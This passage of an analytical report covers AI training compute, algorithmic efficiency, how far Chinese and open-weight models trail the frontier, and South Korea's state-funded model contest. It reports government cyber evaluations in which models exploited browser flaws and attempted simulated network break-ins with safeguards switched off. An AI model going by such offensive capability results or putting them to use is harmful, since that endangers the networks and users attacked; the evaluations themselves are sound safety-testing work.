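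The gains from data may even be greater for small developers. A small model has little capacity, so it needs good text, while a large one can still learn something from poorer text. Patel and Han suspect that better recipes helped mostly by preventing very large training runs from breaking down, which benefits whoever can afford such runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

The worked example gave the follower and the leader the same threefold gain. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most important gains are larger for those with more compute. They took an earlier estimate that pre-training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 and tried to find out which changes had produced the improvement.

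First they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor. Most of the modern components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

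They then trained networks of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and compared Transformers with the older LSTM design, which reads text one token at a time. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower error, for which both needed more compute, the factor was 29. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

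| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware improved over a decade.

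The figure of 352 is extrapolated some five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and better-tuned LSTMs could reduce the figure. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

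A middle power that could pay for a training run the size of V3's, about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would get almost the full benefit of the Transformer, because such a run is already far larger than the compute budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their trends. The greater worry is a future design whose advantage also grows with scale. In an earlier version of the study, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold at 30 times that amount. If a new design behaved the same way, a leader with 30 times the follower's compute would gain about four times as much from it. The leader might also notice it first, because a design that helps only in large runs can look unremarkable in small experiments.

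*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the idea to its limit with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms, which helps only up to the level of T. If the follower has a T of 1 and the leader a T of 30, raising A from 5 to 15 triples the leader's capability from 150 to 450, while the follower's stays at 1. The paper offers this as an extreme case. It also suggests another reading of Gundlach's result, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their employers were scaling up. A lab that expected to stay small might look for and find different methods.

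Sanderson and colleagues tested this distinction. They call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in larger runs. In published results, the biggest gains were compute-dependent. They credit the Transformer with a 20- to 50-fold efficiency gain and mixture of experts with a 7- to 11-fold gain. Two compute-independent changes, layer normalization and rotary embeddings, gave gains of about 1.7-fold each. Layer normalization keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode the distance between tokens.

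For their own experiments, they trained modified and unmodified versions of GPT-2 in two sizes for 50,000 steps each. They divided the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given error by the number the modified one needed, so a result below 1 means the change wasted compute.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
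| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shared keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. This improvement with scale was expected, but neither method became an advantage, and the researchers lacked the resources to test larger models or mixture of experts. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would be worth more to small developers than to the leaders, but the two sizes tested are too close together to show whether it would.

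### What the leaders trained and spent

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated at more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, some 150 times as much as V3, and in 2026 it was still the largest run for which Epoch had an estimate. Companies now disclose so little that figures for newer models are guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, supposes 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would be about 400 times as much as V3.

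Larger training runs did not always produce better models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, possibly because xAI's methods were less efficient. The article adds that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, whereas earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last. An analysis listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The final training run is therefore an incomplete measure of a leading lab's advantage.

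The total compute available to a lab is a better measure. Epoch AI estimated it for the end of 2025 from financial filings, companies' statements about electrical power and its own study of data centres. It expressed the result as an equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
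| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. Even the smallest of the five had roughly twelve times the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek at the start of the year. Amodei was, if anything, cautious in forecasting that American companies would have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027.

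Spending rose just as quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, against $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year, part of it for leases and power contracts. Axios observed the pattern Amodei had described, in which computing was becoming much cheaper but usage was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising.

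The five leading labs together probably accounted for less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI for 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A middle power could in principle rent some of the rest, but most of it has American owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world total.

### Final runs, experiments and customers

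A developer needs compute for the final training run, for experiments and other research before it, and for serving users afterwards. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separated spending on the first two for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute and assumptions about how fully the companies used their chips and what they paid per hour.

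| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

In theory, a follower should need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. The error margins are wide, and leaving out one family of MiniMax models would cut final runs' share of its research compute spending to about 12%. But even at MiniMax's 22.6%, a company that spent $5.6 million on final runs would have a research compute bill of about $25 million, or $58 million at OpenAI's share, with salaries on top.

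Serving users takes much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Its revenue of $4.5 billion covered serving and less than half of the research compute, and investors paid for the rest. A national lab with few customers would avoid most of the cost of serving, but it would also lack that revenue, so its government would have to pay for the experiments.

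## DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3: how far behind later Chinese models were

R1 came close to the frontier of January 2025. To keep pace, DeepSeek or another Chinese company had to come close again after the leading American companies had improved their models, and to do it with far fewer chips. Several Chinese companies tried in 2026. Estimates of their lag range from about two to ten months, largely because the estimates measure different things.

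### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026, sixteen months after V3. The larger of its two versions, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), pre-training used 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is about three times V3's training compute, but only about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model released nine months earlier.

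DeepSeek was still finding large gains in efficiency. V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, has 13 billion active parameters and took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, less than V3. Even so, its base model beat that of V3.2, DeepSeek's previous release, on most of the company's tests. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which beat the much larger V4 Pro at about a quarter of the price per token.

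V4 Pro was harder to train than V3, whose final run never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. V4 Pro's training loss kept jumping, and going back to a checkpoint helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the experts, which the router seemed to make worse. They had the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters, and they capped the extreme values. Both changes worked, though the engineers say they do not fully understand why.

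ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays Chinese press reports of a serious training failure in mid-2025, when DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The company eventually trained V4 on Nvidia chips. According to the same reports, DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash, had put off work on image generation, and had lost leading engineers to Tencent, ByteDance and others. In April 2026 it began to look for outside investors, although Liang Wenfeng had once said that money was never a problem. It also warned customers that it had too few high-end chips to serve V4 Pro at full capacity.

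DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 Pro was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. On those tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like R1, it did best on tasks where a program can check the answer. It was rated 3,206 in programming contests, compared with 3,168 for GPT-5.4. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 57.9%, compared with 75.6% for Gemini. ChinaTalk said the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek estimated.

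### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students and questions at the same time. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

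p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimated the capabilities of 35 models and the difficulties of the tasks in 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fitted the models' results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then converted the capabilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

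V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3<sup>460/200</sup>). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. A task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten should yield to GPT-5.5 in 58% of attempts. But where V4 Pro already succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve on that by nine percentage points, so easy tests make the two models look much alike. Some of CAISI's results show the same pattern:

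| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges (%) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (%) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles (%) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software (%) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions (%) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
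| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics (%) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Overall score | All five domains | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI converted the score into months by finding an American model at a similar level, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

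Some of CAISI's other choices are open to objection. It gave equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For V4 Pro, it lists only one test each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, and the model was far behind on both. Each of those tests counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined, on which V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to predict its results on the rest.

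CAISI also limited how many tokens a model could use on long tasks, which may have lowered V4 Pro's scores more than its rivals'. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek had reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. A single capability score also describes a model that is equally good at everything more accurately than one that is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking.

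CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so its evaluations might favor American companies. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". That evaluation found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best one. But seven months later, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an agency that only wanted to flatter American companies would be unlikely to report.

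Outside evidence also suggests that the choice of tests affects the measured gap more than who runs them. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to, and the test's questions can leak into the training data. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore reasonable for unfamiliar work, while DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is fairly accurate for mathematics and contest programming.

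### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, 75% more than V4 Pro. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while the two best American models scored 60 and 59. Ryan Fedasiuk and others argued that China had caught up.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the best open-weight model was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same index, at 30% of the price. A buyer might well decide that, for work either model can do, two points aren't worth paying about three times as much.

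Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less impressed. He thought K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six. Moonshot had run all its tests at maximum effort, which uses far more tokens than most comparisons allow. Mowshowitz also attributed much of the improvement to K3's size, and doubted that Moonshot could increase model size that much again soon.

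Hacking tests supported the sceptics. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

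The other test was a simulated break-in to a company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got through 17 steps on average, and the best American models got through 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

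These were preliminary results on a few tests, and CAISI and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the American models refuse such work. K3 may also be unusually weak at hacking. Even so, the results show that a model can score three points below the top of a general index and still fail at the hardest part of a difficult job.

### Counting the lag in days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index from Artificial Analysis and counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching that score and the developer publishing the open model's weights. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, was 64 days behind.

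The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

In June, Dborin (2026) reported in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open-source models' average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The date in the title comes from extending the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until it reaches zero, a projection Dborin did not believe.

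Epoch AI's general index also shows little change. In October 2025 it put the best open-weight models three months behind on average. Its figure for the first five months of 2026 was four months.

The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated break-in, it did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. The open models were cheap, however. A full run of the break-in cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro.

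In September the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and two analyses gave different estimates of how far behind it was. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. The paper concluded that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic and had already predicted that such abilities would spread. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's cyber index instead and found a somewhat longer lag.

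| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | R1 at release, general index | 130 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 when its weights came out, general index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
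| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3, building attacks | about 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they rely on different tests. Estimates for V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it matched a version of Claude Sonnet that was 2.2 months old, the smallest gap recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. General indexes rely heavily on tests that many developers know and prepare for. The longest lags come from private tests and from long tasks in which one mistake can spoil every later step.

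The measured lag also depends on which release dates are compared. The 95-day lag for K3 runs from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to 27 July, when K3's weights were published. If Raschka had counted back from K3's launch on 16 July instead, the lag would have been 84 days. The 130-day lag for R1 starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek had compared R1 with the finished o1, released that December, which made the gap look like a single month. All these methods count from the American model's release, so the true lag is longer if the company had the model for months before releasing it.

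Converting points into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the average gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points, and compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but the margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Some of that error probably affects all the models alike and cancels out in comparisons, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

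Finally, some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is longer than its figures for open-weight models, partly because the average covers years when China was further behind and the best open-weight models often came from Meta.

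A developer's nationality no longer explains which open-weight models lead, either. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the frontier. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so computing power alone did not bring it closer to the frontier.

For a middle power, the most important fact about China's leading models is that they came from several companies. DeepSeek led with R1, and Moonshot and Z.ai led at various points in 2026, so tracking only the best Chinese model doesn't show when individual companies fell behind. DeepSeek's own progress was less steady than China's. Its V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. V4 then arrived months late. A country with a single national developer should expect progress more like DeepSeek's than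 China's, because it would have no second company to make up for a failed training run.

### What a constant lag can hide

If the best open-weight models stay three to eight months behind, they are keeping pace in the sense defined earlier. But how far behind they are in capability depends on how much the leading models improve in that time.

The research group METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a human would need. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. The leader's tasks were therefore longer by a factor of:

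2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

When the leader can handle 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 could, a follower 4.4 months behind can handle tasks of about seven hours. Eleven months later, at the same rate of progress, the leader can handle 48-hour tasks and the follower tasks of about 28 hours. The lag and the ratio of 1.74 are unchanged, but the difference has grown from 5 hours to 20. If the leader's doubling time fell to three months, the ratio would rise to about 2.8 even if the lag stayed the same.

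Mozilla's data also show that the length of tasks open-weight models could complete had been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates lasted, the open models would catch up in about 11 months.

However, the leaders seem to have sped up since the spring. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 159 with the Pro version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 1.1 points a month. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a rise of about 2.2 points a month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Scores from different dates may not be exactly comparable, because new tests can shift the scale. But if the rate did double, a follower that stayed four months behind throughout would now trail by about twice as many points.

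Whether that matters depends on the use, as it did with efficiency gains. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open models always catching up. A company competing at those tasks cares about the difference in capability. Someone defending a network cares more about how many months behind open models are, because that is the time left to prepare before anyone can download the same ability. GLM-5.3 was not the best model in the world, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each version attacked.

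### Distillation

Some of this closeness may come from the leaders' own models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and Mowshowitz thought that K3 had clearly learned from Claude, though he thought this was far from the whole explanation. Outsiders know less than the accusations suggest, and cannot say how many months of lag distillation has saved. The OpenAI text in V3's training data may have been there by accident, as DeepSeek maintains. V4's report describes in detail how DeepSeek distilled its own models, training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming and then training one model to imitate them all. K3 could be weak at hacking because it learned from Claude, which would have refused many such requests, but the weakness fits equally well with Moonshot having spent little effort on hacking.

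Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but cannot remove it, because the follower has to wait until the leader's model is available, then collect its answers and train on them. Training on those answers saves the follower much of the expense of working out how to produce them. If the leaders stopped improving, followers could catch up cheaply, but they would then have to pay for the next advance themselves, including the failed experiments. A leader can make copying harder by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected defenders. Z.ai still came close within months, so it must have had other ways of getting there, either through its own research or by learning from models that were easier to access. Distillation can make up for some of the chips and researchers a middle power lacks, but only as long as another developer keeps funding frontier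 models and selling access to them.

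## South Korea: a state-funded contest to match the frontier

South Korea has tested the January 2025 claim more thoroughly than any other middle power. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest in which Korean companies would build large models from scratch on state-funded chips. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A team that only matched the leading models of June 2025 would miss that goal, because the leaders were sure to improve before the contest ended.

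### How the contest worked

Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the internet company Naver's cloud business, the games company NC's AI subsidiary and a start-up called Upstage. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the plan as a tournament. The government would evaluate the teams about every six months, drop the weakest and give its resources to the rest, until two remained at the end of 2026.

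SK Telecom and Naver had their own chips. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from them and divided these among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data such as books, news articles and broadcasts, most of it available to all the teams, and gave each team about $2 million more to buy its own data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, though only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the budget for the whole contest at about $350 million.

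The ministry let teams use open-source tools but required them to train their models from newly initialized weights, meaning parameters that have learned nothing yet. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* also lists an architecture of the team's own among the ministry's criteria, although Kan and colleagues report that officials eventually accepted foreign ones. The rule on weights makes the contest a good test of the claim, because nobody could enter with a lightly adapted Chinese or American model. It is less clear whether the ministry would have caught a team that trained on a foreign model's answers, though outside experts did read the teams' training logs.

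Naver's model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models to handle pictures and sound. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a recording into numbers that the language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry disqualified it under the rule in January 2026. Naver chose not to reapply, so the contest lost one of the few Korean companies that had trained language models before ChatGPT.

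NC AI was eliminated in the same round because it had the lowest score. LG's team came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry had planned to keep four teams, so it held an extra selection and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up little known outside the industry.

### The results of August 2026

The four teams published new models in July. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, so it is about the size of DeepSeek-V3. The ministry announced the results on 18 August. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency.

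The teams averaged 28.8 out of 35 with the experts and 17.6 out of 25 with users, but only 22.5 out of 40 on the benchmarks. No team scored more than 30 on the benchmarks, the vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said at a briefing transcribed by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

The Asia Business Daily (2026) gives the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The leaders' scores below date from 13 August and come from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

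| Model | Developer | Index score | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 63 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 61 | 97% |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 49% |

A team needed about 60 to reach 95% of the top score. Money Today put the threshold at 57, which would be right if the top score were 60. Motif fell short of both figures, and the other three teams were far below them. The target was reasonable, since China's Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, when the leader had 60.

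LG's results show how much the choice of tests matters. In January it earned 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points and also came first with the experts and users. On some of that round's tests, LG and Upstage both got full marks. Half a year later, LG scored lowest of the four on an index that uses different tests and ranks models from around the world. The January scores had made Korea look much closer to the frontier than it was.

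Ryu said at the briefing that the gap between Korean models and the best in the world had narrowed since the first round, and that Korea had strengthened its place as the third AI power after the United States and China. Both statements may be true. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside those two countries. But a country can rank third and still be far behind, and the best Korean model was 16 points behind the leader.

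The ministry then eliminated Motif, and LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through.

### Chips and money, compared with DeepSeek's

For the rest of 2026 the government is increasing its supply of Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than DeepSeek's H800, from about 768 to about 1,000. The three teams do not have to share these chips, though many reports leave this unclear. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the project supplied about 1,000 chips to each company, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

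The cost fits the reading that each team gets a thousand chips. A ministry official put six months' rental at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion for all three. At about 1,350 won to the dollar, 40 billion won is about $30 million. A thousand chips running for half a year provide about 4.4 million chip-hours, so the ministry expected to pay about $6.80 per chip-hour. If the three teams shared a thousand chips, the price would be more than $20 per chip-hour, which is implausibly high.

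| | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | One Korean team, July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to 2,048 H800s | about 1,000 B200s |
| Chip-hours | 2.94 million | about 4.4 million |
| Price per hour | $2 (assumed) | about $6.80 |
| Cost | $5.87 million | about $30 million |
| Work included | final training only | everything the team does |

By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H800. Six months' allotment therefore equals about 10 million H800-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together.

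The teams trained the models the ministry judged in August on the smaller allotment of chips they had in the first half of the year. If each team had 768 chips for six months, it had the equivalent of roughly 7.6 million H800-hours, about two and a half times DeepSeek's figure. The teams could also read DeepSeek's papers and everything other developers had published since. By the reasoning of January 2025, the chips and the published research should have been plenty.

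The last row of the table suggests why it was not. If a Korean team used 10% to 23% of its chip time for final runs, as Denain and Wu estimated for three other developers, those runs had the equivalent of 0.7 to 1.7 million H800-hours, less than V3 had. The true figure may be higher, because developers following others can skip some experiments, and SK Telecom and others could add their own chips. The frontier had also advanced in the year and a half since R1.

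### Motif

Motif is the best evidence that a company can still achieve a lot on a small budget. It has fewer than 30 employees and has raised $17 million. It left its parent company, the AI infrastructure software firm Moreh, in February 2025 and released its first model, with only 2.6 billion parameters, that June. Thirteen months later it published Motif 3, which beat rival models from SK Telecom and LG with less than half their parameters.

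Motif did this on 768 B200s, the number the government was supplying to each team. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. At the ministry's rental price, that would pay for 768 chips for four months, which is consistent with Motif entering the contest early in the year and publishing its model in July. That much computing equals about 5 million H800-hours, or 1.7 times what DeepSeek used for the final runs of V3 and R1. The $15 million estimate leaves out salaries, data and whatever Motif had learned from its earlier models.

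Like DeepSeek, Motif built much of its own technology. It designed the model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It also wrote its own optimizer, which decides how each training step changes the parameters, and its own kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. This experience probably matters more than the $15 million. The other teams scored 10 to 16 points lower, even though they had comparable chips and, in the case of LG and SK Telecom, much richer owners.

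Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of models from Nvidia and Thinking Machines, an American start-up that raised $2 billion in its first funding round. They conclude that training a nearly state-of-the-art open model is "well within budget for every major nation state". But they also write that a gap of ten points on the index has almost always meant a step change in capability, such as the one from GPT-4o to o1. By that measure, Motif 3 was a full step behind Kimi K3 and more than a step and a half behind Claude Opus. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that $15 million and a very good team can produce a model one step behind the best open one.

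Critics dispute Motif's score of 47, accusing the company of tuning its model to the tests. Motif admits that it bought datasets related to the Artificial Analysis index, but it denies cramming for the tests and says it also scored well in categories where the data didn't help. *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) describes nine categories, and Motif led the Korean teams in six of them, including programming and the use of banking software. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. Artificial Analysis reported no sign of systematic memorization or overfitting, so the ministry did not deduct any points.

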